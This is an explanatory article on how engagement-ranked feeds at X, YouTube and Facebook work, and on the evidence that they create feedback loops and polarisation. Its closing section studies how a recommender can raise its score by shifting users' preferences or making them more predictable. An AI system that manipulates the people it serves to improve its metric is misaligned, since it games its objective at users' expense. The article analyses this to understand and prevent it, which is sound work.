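# How recommender systems built for engagement produce feedback loops and polarisation

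## How a feed ranked for engagement works

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or news stories, for each person who uses it. Recommenders produce the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and TikTok's For You page. The first ones, in the early 1990s, filtered email and news postings, and they spread as catalogues grew. A large platform holds far more than anyone could look through, so software has to narrow the selection. Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* describes this job as helping people choose among a great many items, usually by cutting them to a few.

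The simplest feed is chronological. It shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, and needs no prediction. Most large platforms now order posts by predicted engagement. Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Critics have argued for more than a decade that this choice has political consequences, because it creates feedback loops that drive people apart. By their argument, this could happen even if no firm told its software to divide people, because a recommender's selections change what people do, and it then uses that behaviour to make its next predictions.

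How far that happens is an empirical question, and some confident early answers have held up poorly. Vendrov and Nixon listed political radicalisation among the side effects of these systems, then added a note in 2021 conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". Researchers have since run much larger studies. Knowing what the software does helps in judging what those studies can show.

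### Candidates, predictions and weights

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes much of its ranking code. When a user opens the app, the recommender first gathers candidate posts. According to the overview that accompanies the code, some come from accounts the user follows and others from accounts the user doesn't follow. This stage has to be quick and rough because it reduces an enormous number of posts to a list short enough to score more closely.

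The candidates then go to the ranker, the part of the recommender that scores and orders them. For each post, the ranker estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The estimates come from a statistical model that engineers train on logs of what the platform showed each person and what that person did next. If people with similar histories have often replied to posts of a certain kind, the model predicts a higher chance of a reply to the next such post. X uses one large neural network for this and applies it to both pools together.

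That leaves several probabilities for every post, and a feed needs a single order. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃) + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the number of points the firm assigns to that reaction. The score is therefore the expected number of points from showing this post to this user once. The ranker sorts posts by score, filters remove those the user should not see, and the highest-scoring posts that remain fill the screen.

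Suppose post A shows a neighbour's garden in a photograph and post B sneers at the local council. A like is worth 1 point. The last two columns differ only in the value of a reply.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 10 | Score if a reply is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 4% | 5% | 0.54 | 0.09 |

With replies at 10 points, A (the garden) scores (0.10 × 1) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.20 and B (the sneer) scores (0.04 × 1) + (0.05 × 10) = 0.54, so B ranks first. With replies at 1 point, A ranks first. B overtakes A once a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. A high weight on replies therefore promotes the sneer, even though nobody set out to promote arguments. Whoever chose the weight may have wanted more conversation, but the formula counts a predicted reply the same whether it will be congratulation or abuse.

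A feed can realistically give a reply ten times the weight of a like. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists weights that Business Insider read from X's code in August 2026. A reply was worth about 5 points, a like 0.5, a repost 1, and copying a post's link 20. Platforms across the industry adjust their weights often, so such figures date quickly. By early December, a like on X was worth 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. Twitter also changed its file of weights soon after it first released its code in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

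Weights can also be negative. Twitter's 2023 formula put a large negative weight on the predicted chance that a user would mark a post "not interested". If B in the example had a 1% chance of that response, a weight of −50 would lower its score by 0.50 points to 0.04, well below A's. So a ranker of this type does not necessarily favour provocation. Much depends on which reactions the firm records and how it weights them, and a user angry enough to reply may never mark the post "not interested".

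### Why firms count reactions

Engagement data is plentiful because every screen a user scrolls past produces some, and no one has to fill in a questionnaire. It also arrives quickly, so an engineer who changes a weight on Monday can compare clicks by Tuesday. To find out whether people are glad of how they spent the year, the engineer has to wait until the year is over. Higher engagement also tends to bring in more revenue, because most platforms sell advertising and can show more of it during a longer visit. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, who led a 2026 study of X's feed, says platforms rely on engagement because it is "easy to measure".

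Firms usually state a goal other than engagement. Meta's *Ranking and content*, for example, describes Facebook's aim as making sure that people see posts they find valuable. Logs don't record value, so firms optimise engagement as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal that people care about. Engagement is often a decent proxy, because people tend to watch what they enjoy and skip what bores them, but it misleads when their behaviour doesn't match what they value.

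In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's For You feed with a feed of the accounts they followed. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts that matched them. Amplification means extra exposure relative to a stated baseline, which here is the feed of followed accounts. The result is evidence against treating engagement as agreement. It does not prove that the posts were worthless to users, some of whom may have been glad to read views they rejected.

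Optimising for a measure tends to widen the gap between it and what it is meant to track. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Replies may track interest well across an ordinary mix of posts, but a ranker that selects for the most replies will also pick out posts that people answer because they are irritated, and authors who notice will start writing to attract them. X appears to have run into this problem. On Mick's reading of the December code, the company now labels posts that fish for replies, and a labelled post may lose its reply points.

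### Loops and cascades

If the sneer at the council reached the top of many feeds and made the town's online conversation nastier, that would be a side effect, meaning a result of optimisation that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. The scoring formula has no term for the tone of the town's conversation, so a change in tone affects the score only through the likes and replies that come with it.

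Some side effects of ranking for engagement reinforce themselves through a feedback loop, in which recommendations change a user's behaviour and that behaviour shapes later recommendations. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe this loop in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*. A user clicks on some kinds of post more than others, so the recommender, which optimises at least partly for engagement, shows more of those kinds. The user's beliefs or tastes then drift towards what they are shown, which is called a preference shift, and they become even more selective about what they click on.

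Stray and colleagues add qualifications that popular accounts tend to skip. The software controls only the step from what people engage with to what they see. The other two steps depend on human psychology and on everything else in a person's life, so redesigning the ranker affects them only indirectly. Loops also occur outside recommenders. Cable news producers, for example, adjust their coverage to chase ratings, though over longer periods. A loop eventually settles, because people have limited time and listen to friends and family, and because many recommenders include a step that forces some variety into the feed. The loop's importance depends on how far a person has moved by then, so one that settles after a slight drift would matter little, even though it is real.

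A simpler form of the loop can occur even if nobody changes their mind. A ranker learns from people's reactions to the posts they see. If it ranks garden photographs so low that someone rarely sees them, the system gets almost no further evidence of whether that person would like them, so an early wrong guess can persist.

A social cascade is a chain of reactions between people, in which each reaction changes what others see and so how they react. One resident answers the sneer, that resident's followers see the exchange, a few join in, and supporters of the council argue back. Each new reply can raise the ranker's estimate that the next reader will reply too, which puts the post in front of more people. Authors are also part of the chain. Someone whose careful post on the council's budget got little response can see what did better. Stray and colleagues point out that producers have an incentive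 to make whatever the loops reward, which changes the material available to the recommender. Loops and cascades often occur together, and researchers have built formal models of both.

Writers on the subject often call such effects emergent, meaning that they arise from the interaction of the ranker, its users and its authors, and that no line of code contains them. The example ranker has two weights and some probabilities but no instruction to favour quarrels, so the effect is hard to spot by reading the code. It can still be foreseen, and a firm that has measured the effect and keeps the weight has made a decision about it.

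### Four things called polarisation

Polarisation is the outcome that worries people most, and the word has at least four meanings. Two of them are more extreme opinions, where people with moderate views on tax or immigration move towards the ends, and affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Survey researchers commonly measure this gap by asking for ratings from 0 to 100, so a person who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. Either kind of polarisation can occur without the other, so someone with mild views on tax may still detest the other party.

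People also use "polarisation" to mean that left and right no longer see the same material. "Filter bubble" and "echo chamber" describe this kind of separation, and Stray and colleagues document how little agreement there is about either term. The activist Eli Pariser, who popularised "filter bubble" in 2011, used it to mean a private universe of information for each person. Bruns later used it to mean a group whose members prefer to talk among themselves. Studies of filter bubbles may also have no measurement in common. One team calculated how much of people's news browsing over four weeks went to sites of the opposite slant, and another averaged the slant of the videos that YouTube recommended.

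The remaining sense is more hostile content, meaning more insult and contempt in the posts, regardless of who reads them or what those readers end up thinking.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another, and they can move in opposite directions. A quarrel under post B requires people from both sides, so a feed may become more hostile because its audiences are mixing. People with extreme opinions are not necessarily isolated either. Stray and colleagues cite a study in which people who visited websites with white supremacist content were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to visit the New York Times site within the month. Types of study also differ in what they can detect. An audit, an outside study that records what a deployed recommender shows, can detect separate audiences or hostile content. On its own it cannot detect a change in opinions or in feelings towards the other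 party, and if it uses automated accounts, there are no opinions to measure.

### The chain that evidence has to test

The argument that engagement ranking polarises people is a causal chain:

objective → exposure → reaction → changed users and authors → new data

A firm sets an objective for the ranker, such as a weighted sum in which replies count heavily, or watch time, which YouTube adopted in place of clicks in 2012. Under an objective that favours replies, more people see a sneering post about the council and fewer see a post about a garden. Users react to what they see. The posts and the reactions may lead users to think worse of the council or its supporters, and may teach authors which posts spread. The resulting changes in behaviour are logged, engineers train the next version of the ranker on the new data, and the cycle repeats.

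Any step in this chain may fail to happen. People may see more contempt without being affected by it, or authors may not change how they write. A firm can test whether the objective changes exposure by changing a weight and looking at the feeds that result. Testing whether exposure changes users is much harder, because someone has to measure what people think and compare them with similar people whose feeds stayed the same. Correlations are a poor substitute for this comparison. Political hostility may be higher in regions with heavy internet use even if the heavy users and the hostile residents are different people.

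Stray and colleagues reviewed the research in 2023 and judged that each of the three steps in their loop probably exists in some form, though the effects vary with context and may be small. The studies they relied on measured different things in different places, so nobody could combine the results to show a complete loop. The only study they cited that covered all three steps was a simulation.

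## Company records from YouTube and Facebook

Most of the evidence on the start of that chain, where a firm picks an objective and the objective changes what people see, comes from the firms themselves. They tell creators about changes, their engineers publish papers, and occasionally an employee or a court releases documents that the firm meant to keep private. YouTube's record is especially useful because the company has changed its objective several times and has usually said what problem it wanted to fix.

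### Clicks and the reply girls

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and shared links, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube's 2021 history of the software. Around 2010 its personal recommendations relied heavily on co-visitation, which means suggesting videos that other people had watched along with the current one. These suggestions performed about twice as well as a list of the most viewed videos, and recommendations produced about 60% of the video clicks on the home page.

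A system that rewards clicks and views will reward a misleading thumbnail if enough people click on it. In early 2012 YouTube also gave great weight to video responses, so a reply to a popular video could appear at the top of the suggestions beside it. Some women, soon known as "reply girls", began uploading short and often pointless responses to popular videos, with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Many viewers clicked "dislike", but the software counted dislikes as engagement and ranked the videos higher. Alejandra Gaitan, the best known of them, reportedly earned around $100 from a typical video and close to $1,000 from some popular ones. Others copied her, and users uploaded videos in protest.

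The episode is good evidence that authors adapt to a ranking rule. The format made little commercial sense without the rule, and when YouTube announced a change in March 2012, Gaitan worried that it would end almost every reply channel. The episode is not evidence about whether viewers' opinions changed.

### Watch time and the billion-hour goal

The March change made suggested videos depend more on how long people watched. YouTube applied the same principle to search that October. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a 2012 post for creators, YouTube explained that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. It now wanted suggestions to increase a person's total viewing, counting "successive views thereafter" as well as the next one. According to YouTube's later account, views immediately fell by 20%, while time spent watching rose.

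Besides complaining about clickbait, YouTube gave commercial reasons for favouring watch time. Viewers were watching over 4 billion hours a month, but households still spent several hours a day on television, and the company wanted a larger place in people's lives. More viewing would also create more chances to earn revenue. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, so it used watch time as a proxy for satisfaction. Creators began testing the new rule immediately. Some shortened their videos to raise the share that viewers finished, while others lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this could backfire.

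Late in 2012, YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Cristos Goodrow, who led the engineering work, recounts this in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018) and says YouTube reached the target in October 2016. The target was about seven and a half times the 2012 level. In *Cristos Goodrow*, a later episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host put daily viewing at over a billion hours and the number of users at about 1.9 billion, or roughly half an hour a day each.

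Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including staff pay and the design of the recommender. Critics inside and outside the company told reporters that the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. These reports are credible evidence of a strong incentive to increase viewing, but they don't establish how many outlandish videos the incentive promoted or what would have happened under another metric.

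### What the engineers maximised

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described how YouTube's recommender used watch time. Like X's recommender, it had a candidate stage and a ranker, each with its own neural network. The ranking objective was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression (one display of a video to one user).

If 100 people see a misleading thumbnail and 10 click on it but leave after a minute, the video earns 0.1 minutes of watch time per impression. If 4 in 100 people click on a documentary and watch for 10 minutes, it earns 0.4 minutes and ranks higher despite fewer clicks. YouTube's engineers estimated watch time per impression by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes or a no. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary on the computer science blog The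 Morning Paper, explains that each click counts in proportion to the time watched. For the documentary, the model would learn odds of 40 minutes watched to 96 impressions without a click, or about 0.42, which is close to the true 0.4 because clicks are rare.

This ranker was largely myopic, optimising only the next response. YouTube had promised in its 2012 post to count later views as well, so its public description of the objective did not quite match the code. The engineers took some precautions against feedback loops. They trained the candidate model on viewing from all over YouTube, including videos embedded in other sites, because a model trained only on its own recommendations would have had trouble finding new material. They also used the same number of training examples from each user so that a small group of heavy viewers couldn't dominate.

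A loop in the data was still a problem two years later, when *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) tackled a "rich get richer" effect, in which a new model recommends a video because the old model recommended it a lot. In a simplified case analysed in the paper, a new model without a correction recommends each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old model showed it. Suppose video A has a reward of 1 and the old model chose it 90% of the time, while video B has a reward of 3 and was chosen 10% of the time. The new model will choose A 75% of the time (0.9 against 0.3), even though B's reward is three times as large.

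The engineers fixed this by giving more weight to examples that the old system had rarely shown. In a live trial, the share of nominations from outside the most nominated videos nearly tripled. Total viewing time didn't change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which the engineers took as a sign of greater enjoyment. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing many suggestions at once, raised viewing time by 0.85%.

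Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. Their system was long-horizon in that it optimised the sum of responses over a period, not just the next response. They describe the aim as users' "long term satisfaction", but the period was 4 to 10 hours and the reward came from activity such as clicks and watch time. The length of that period matters for claims that YouTube trained its software to radicalise people over months. Theorists have good reason to ask whether such a system could gain by changing its users, but this one received no direct reward for changes that increased activity months later. It was also one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranker set the final order.

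By 2019 engineers were writing openly about the difference between what people do and what they value. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicted several behaviours at once. Some measured engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and others measured satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The ranker combined the predictions by weighted multiplication, and staff tuned the weights by hand, so people still had to decide how much engagement to give up for satisfaction.

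The team evaluated the design with A/B tests, which randomly give some users a new version and compare them with the rest. The best variant raised the engagement measure by 0.45% and the survey-based satisfaction measure by 3.07%, so in this case the two could improve together. The engineers also tried to correct for position bias, the tendency to click on whatever is near the top. A click partly reflects where the old ranker put a video, so a new ranker trained to treat clicks as pure preference will put the video there again. They added a small side network to estimate the effect of position, then left position out when ranking, and engagement rose by 0.24%.

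These papers are strong evidence of how the recommenders were designed, since engineers had to specify the objective exactly to build them. The randomised trials also show that the changes affected users' behaviour, but none reported results on political attitudes, hostility or extreme viewing. Engineers at YouTube knew about feedback loops and published ways to reduce them. However, they studied loops that made recommendations less accurate, and an accurate recommender can still have bad effects on politics.

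### Critics and "borderline" videos

Public criticism peaked in 2018. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, argued that the pursuit of watch time favoured divisive and conspiratorial videos. He wrote software that followed chains of suggestions from a starting search, and in February 2018 the Guardian published its results from the 2016 US election. Most of the partisan videos the program found near the top of the recommendations favoured Donald Trump. YouTube rejected his method and conclusions, saying that its recommendations reflected what people searched for and chose to watch.

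The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a broader argument in the New York Times a month later. While watching videos of Trump rallies for research, Tufekci found YouTube suggesting white supremacist material. Watching left-wing videos on new accounts led to recommendations of left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. Tufekci inferred that the software had learnt that people stay longer when each video is more extreme than the last. Recommendations to a few accounts can show that such a path exists, but they are weak evidence of how many people follow it. Independent researchers have since tried to measure that number.

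YouTube announced its main response in January 2019. *Up Next* (Kelleher, 2019) noted that it came a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of the same problem. In *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, YouTube promised to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phoney miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the September 11 attacks. The videos stayed available in search and could still reach subscribers. Human evaluators rated a sample of videos, and the company trained a classifier on their ratings to label the rest.

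In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that watch time of such videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. Google's copy of the announcement, *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), gives the same figure for views instead of watch time, though the 2012 switch had shown that the two differ. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported an average fall of 70% in US watch time of such videos from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. According to a footnote, this figure compares four weeks in September and October with the point in January when the work began.

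The 70% fall covers only viewing that came from those recommendations, not from searches, subscriptions or links on other sites. If they had supplied 40% of all viewing of borderline videos, a 70% fall would have cut the total by 28%, provided that nobody found the same videos another way. YouTube also compared viewing before and after the change, without a randomised control group. In June it banned some supremacist videos outright, and if any of those had counted as borderline in January, their removal would have contributed to the fall. And if YouTube used one classifier both to demote videos and to count them, a video that the classifier missed would have been neither demoted nor counted. Even so, a fall this large makes it likely that the company could cut exposure substantially when it chose to.

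YouTube answered its critics at more length in its 2021 history. The company said that many viewers found borderline videos off-putting and that it had seen no evidence they were more engaging on average. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Advertisers often avoided borderline material, so the company lost revenue when people watched it. YouTube also cited independent papers that had found no push towards extreme content.

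These points are evidence against the idea that extreme videos were generally good business. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the ranker showed such videos to susceptible viewers, because a personalised ranker can recommend a video that isn't popular on average. YouTube acknowledged that borderline content satisfied a very small portion of viewers, and a ranker trained on those viewers' behaviour might keep showing it to them.

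### Surveys and the present ranker

Watch time did not measure whether viewers valued or regretted what they watched, so YouTube introduced "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time only if they give it four or five. Because few people answer, a model predicts how everyone else would have rated the video, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers kept out of the training data. In April 2019 Fortune reported that YouTube was also working on a metric called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work.

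Surveys get closer to what people value, but viewers can be satisfied with false videos. In 2021 YouTube gave the example of someone who is very satisfied by videos claiming that the earth is flat. It therefore needed evaluators to judge borderline content separately, and it built their judgements into the ranking as an override. Neither the surveys nor the evaluators' judgements measure whether a satisfying, accurate video makes its audience like the other political party less.

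The next ranker learnt the trade-offs that staff had previously tuned by formula. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, described a system launched on YouTube's watch page and later on its home page and Shorts, its feed of brief videos. It maximises a measure of users' satisfaction with what they watch, added up over time, subject to limits on other objectives. For a single objective the ranking formula is:

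score = [chance of a click ÷ (chance of a click + chance of leaving)] × lift

Both chances apply to the moment when the user looks at that video in the list. Lift is the extra future reward expected if the user clicks on the video instead of leaving the page. A user who leaves may well come back through the home page or a search, so leaving has some value to YouTube as a whole. When the engineers set that value to zero, the watch page's contribution to the metric rose by 0.2%, but the overall metric fell by 0.46%.

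The first version beat the hand-built formula by 0.21%, and a better model of how people scan a list added 0.66%. The system learns from the past few days of behaviour and occasionally promotes a random candidate, which gives it some data on items it would not otherwise have ranked highly. Here too, "long-term" covers only a short period. A few days' data can show whether someone came back to watch more, but will miss a slow change in their politics.

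YouTube has since used language models in two ways. *PLUM* (2025) describes adapting a pre-trained language model to YouTube's data so that it could generate candidate videos directly. YouTube had launched the model for that purpose, and the paper lists ranking as future work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes agents built on language models that propose changes to the recommender and test them on stored data. Promising changes then go to A/B tests on live users. The agents worked on a model that uses reinforcement learning to rank videos on the watch page. On a YouTube-wide metric, their improvements were on average better than 64% of the launches made by the traditional manual process in the previous six months.

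This speeds up a search that engineers used to do by hand, but the final test is still how the changes affect business metrics, which the paper calls "north star" metrics. If those metrics omit a side effect, faster optimisation leaves the company with more changes to check for it and less time to check each one.

YouTube's public guidance is much less specific. Its current help page for creators groups its signals under appeal (whether people choose a video), engagement (whether they keep watching) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). YouTube's Creator Insider channel said in September 2026 that no single metric decides how a video does and that the weights differ by person and device, according to *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* (2026) by OutlierKit, a company that sells analysis tools to creators. That is plausible for a learned ranker, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed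 formula to examine, such as the one X publishes.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made its best-known change of objective in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The stated reason was that research had linked passively scrolling through videos and news to lower wellbeing, and conversation with friends to higher wellbeing. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in September 2021 show that staff were also worried, for commercial reasons, about a decline in comments and other interactions during 2017, which the change might reverse.

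The Journal also published the points Facebook assigned to different interactions. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. With those values, a 1% chance of a significant comment was worth as much as a 30% chance of a like.

Soon after the change, Facebook's own researchers reported that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to the company that divisive posts were doing well while his staff's better work struggled. In Poland, one party's social media team told the researchers that it had raised its share of negative posts from about half to 80% because of the change. Parties in other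 European countries raised similar concerns.

The parties' accounts are stronger evidence that authors responded to the ranker than the reply girls were, because they concern politics and the parties described their own reasons. But the Polish figure was a party's estimate of its own conduct, and blaming Facebook is a convenient excuse for attacking opponents. A stronger test would have compared the same party's posts with its leaflets and broadcasts over the same months, or with posts on a platform whose ranking hadn't changed. The researchers' findings also concern what parties published, not whether readers came to dislike each other more.

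The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook's formula began counting emoji reactions five times as much as likes in 2017, and that staff found the angry emoji especially common on misinformation and toxic posts. The company cut the angry emoji's weight in 2018 and twice more in 2020, reaching zero that September. In internal tests, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active. This is better causal evidence than the parties' complaints, because the company changed a weight and measured the effect on feeds, but it too only concerns what users saw.

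Another fix, removing the ranker's boost for posts predicted to spread through long chains of reshares, was harder to get approved. Staff removed the boost for civic and health posts in 2020. According to an internal account of a meeting with Zuckerberg, he was unwilling to extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. By then the company had known of the side effect for at least a year.

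Facebook replied that any ranking formula can be exploited, that it had worked to limit the harm, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. The last point is true, so Facebook did not start the divisions, but the 2018 change could still have made them worse.

### Leaks and lawsuits

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied the documents behind the 2021 reports and gave them to journalists and regulators. Readers see only what she chose to copy and editors chose to print, and Facebook complained that this selection misrepresented its research. A memo recording a warning to a manager is still good evidence that the manager was warned, but it doesn't reliably show how common the problem was.

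Internal figures can also seem to show cause and effect when they don't. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that, according to a 2016 Facebook presentation, 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through the company's recommendation tools. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have searched for the group if Facebook had never suggested it, so it isn't enough to work out the recommender's effect.

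School districts, states and families in the United States are suing Meta, YouTube's owner Google and other firms over harm to young users. In November 2025, a court filing by the plaintiffs made public a large collection of internal company documents. Reuters reported the filing's account of Project Mercury, a 2020 study that Meta ran with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and the plaintiffs say it buried the result. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, and that participants' existing beliefs about Facebook had influenced their answers.

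Lawyers choose such passages to win a case, and this case is about addiction and mental health, so the filings are only indirect evidence about polarisation. Project Mercury is unusual among internal studies because it changed people's behaviour instead of just observing it. But a week away from Facebook removes friends, groups and advertisements along with the ranking algorithm, so even a flawless study of this kind could not have shown how much of the improvement came from removing the algorithm.

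## Theories of why a recommender gains by changing its users

YouTube's engineers treated feedback loops mainly as a threat to accuracy. Some theorists have instead asked whether a recommender could score better by changing its users. The simplest case to analyse has one user and one recommender, with no followers, arguments or authors.

### Better predictions or more predictable people

Suppose a firm judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that accuracy can rise either because the model gets better at predicting people as they are or because people become easier to predict. If someone clicks on half of the posts they see, with no pattern, any model will be right about half the time. If the same person comes to click on nine posts in ten, a model that always predicts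 a click will be right 90% of the time without having learnt anything more about them.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own outputs. It can happen because the audience changes. A site that shows inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away and keep those with extreme views, who may be easier to predict. It can also happen because the readers who stay change their preferences. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two causes, but the difference matters for polarisation. If moderates left and nobody changed their mind, the site's average reader would still be more extreme.

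Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents many of the crashes it predicts, as intended. A news site, however, wants to better predict the interests its readers already have, and changing the readers would improve the metric without achieving that aim. Krueger and colleagues call this a specification problem, because the metric sets a goal without ruling out unwanted ways of reaching it.

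### When changing the user pays

A hypothetical recommender shows one of two items at each step and earns points for engagement. Item A, a cooking channel, always earns 0.5 points. Item B, a political talk show, earns 0.4 at first. Each time the user sees Item B, they like it a little more, so its next showing earns 0.05 more, up to a limit of 0.9.

| Steps | Total from showing only A | Total from showing only B |
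|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 15.25 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows A, and it keeps showing A because the comparison never changes. A long-horizon system that counts all 20 steps does better by showing B, whose total matches A's after five steps and exceeds it from the sixth. The whole advantage comes from changing the user, since 20 showings at a constant 0.4 would total only 8 points. The user isn't necessarily worse off. The same numbers could describe someone acquiring a taste for opera or for political contempt, and the objective doesn't distinguish between them.

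Krueger and colleagues use three terms for such cases. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, adopt the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it adopts the behaviour. In the example, an incentive to change the user is present over any period of six steps or more, but it is hidden from the myopic system. Training on 20-step totals could reveal it, but a learner that abandoned B after two poor results would still not pursue it. A recommender that leaves its users unchanged may therefore have an incentive to change them that a new training method would reveal.

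Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated news site and simpler "unit tests". Each ranker learnt only to predict the next click. In some runs, the researchers also trained 20 rankers in parallel and periodically replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. This selection could reward a ranker for having made its users more predictable several steps earlier. Selection made users' interests change faster and further than ordinary training did, although it increased the shift only among rankers more than 60% accurate. The researchers programmed the simulated readers' interests to drift, so the experiment shows how a training method can exploit drift but is not evidence that real readers' interests drift.

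Companies also use A/B tests to choose between versions of their software. In the example, a version that shows only A and one that shows only B would perform equally well in a five-step trial, but the B version would do much better in a 20-step trial. Staff who kept the winner would be selecting for changing the user, even if both versions were built to optimise only the next response. So making a ranker myopic is not enough to hide the incentive if the firm chooses between rankers on long-run engagement.

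### Drift without foresight

A myopic system can also change people without any outside selection. Suppose the system in the example occasionally tries an item at random. Once it has happened to show B three times, B earns 0.55, more than A, so the system shows B from then on. If B had started at 0.55, the system would have chosen it from the first step and changed the user just as much.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues analysed this kind of drift mathematically in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). In their model, a user's interest in an item is a number that can rise or fall each time the item appears. They call the process degenerate if this number drifts without limit from its starting value. The degeneracy is weak if the number may keep returning, and strong if it stays away.

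They proved that weak degeneracy follows if the system keeps showing the item forever and the user's interest always has some chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and of falling further when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change be limited in size and that very high or very low interest become more extreme, on average, by at least a fixed amount.

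Whether real people meet these conditions is a separate question, and the simplest version of the model shows how much depends on it:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

The number k describes how the user responds to seeing the item, and b is a constant drift. With b at zero and k at 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten showings. With k at −0.1, it shrinks to about 0.35. Whenever k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level however often the item appears. If people tire of political videos in this way, the feedback loop won't make their interest grow without limit.

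When a user's interests keep moving away from where they started, the ranking system affects how fast they move. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and 100 items, showing the user five of them at each of 5,000 steps. Interests changed most slowly when the system chose items at random. They changed faster under an "oracle" that was given the user's exact current interests and always showed the top five items, without planning ahead. They changed fastest under a system that was given information on which items would raise interest most with each click, and this system also got the most clicks in the long run.

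In the simulation, adding a little random variety to the feed, a common suggestion, sped up the oracle's effect because the user came across items that changed their interests more strongly. Larger amounts slowed it down. A steady supply of new items could stop the drift if the system kept exploring them, but not under the oracle or the system that knew each item's effect.

The model is hard to test on real people because nobody can observe interest directly, though Carroll and colleagues have since tried to estimate preference shifts. It also treats items as unrelated and leaves out other users. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues objected that real recommenders use a reaction to one item to predict reactions to similar ones, in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021). They modelled matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and each item with a short list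 of numbers. One of a film's numbers might record how comic it is, and the user's matching number how much they like comedy. The system multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds the results to score the item for that user.

Kalimeris and colleagues' main assumption was that people slightly reinforce their tastes. If an item's score is positive, the user is a little more likely to enjoy it than the system predicts, and if the score is negative, a little less likely. The system corrects its estimate, but the user's tastes are then stronger than the new estimate too, so the estimated preferences grow stronger at every update. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the system is at rest only when the user has no preferences, and that the slightest initial preference moves it away from that state. They call this preference amplification. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, every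 nonzero score moves further from zero.

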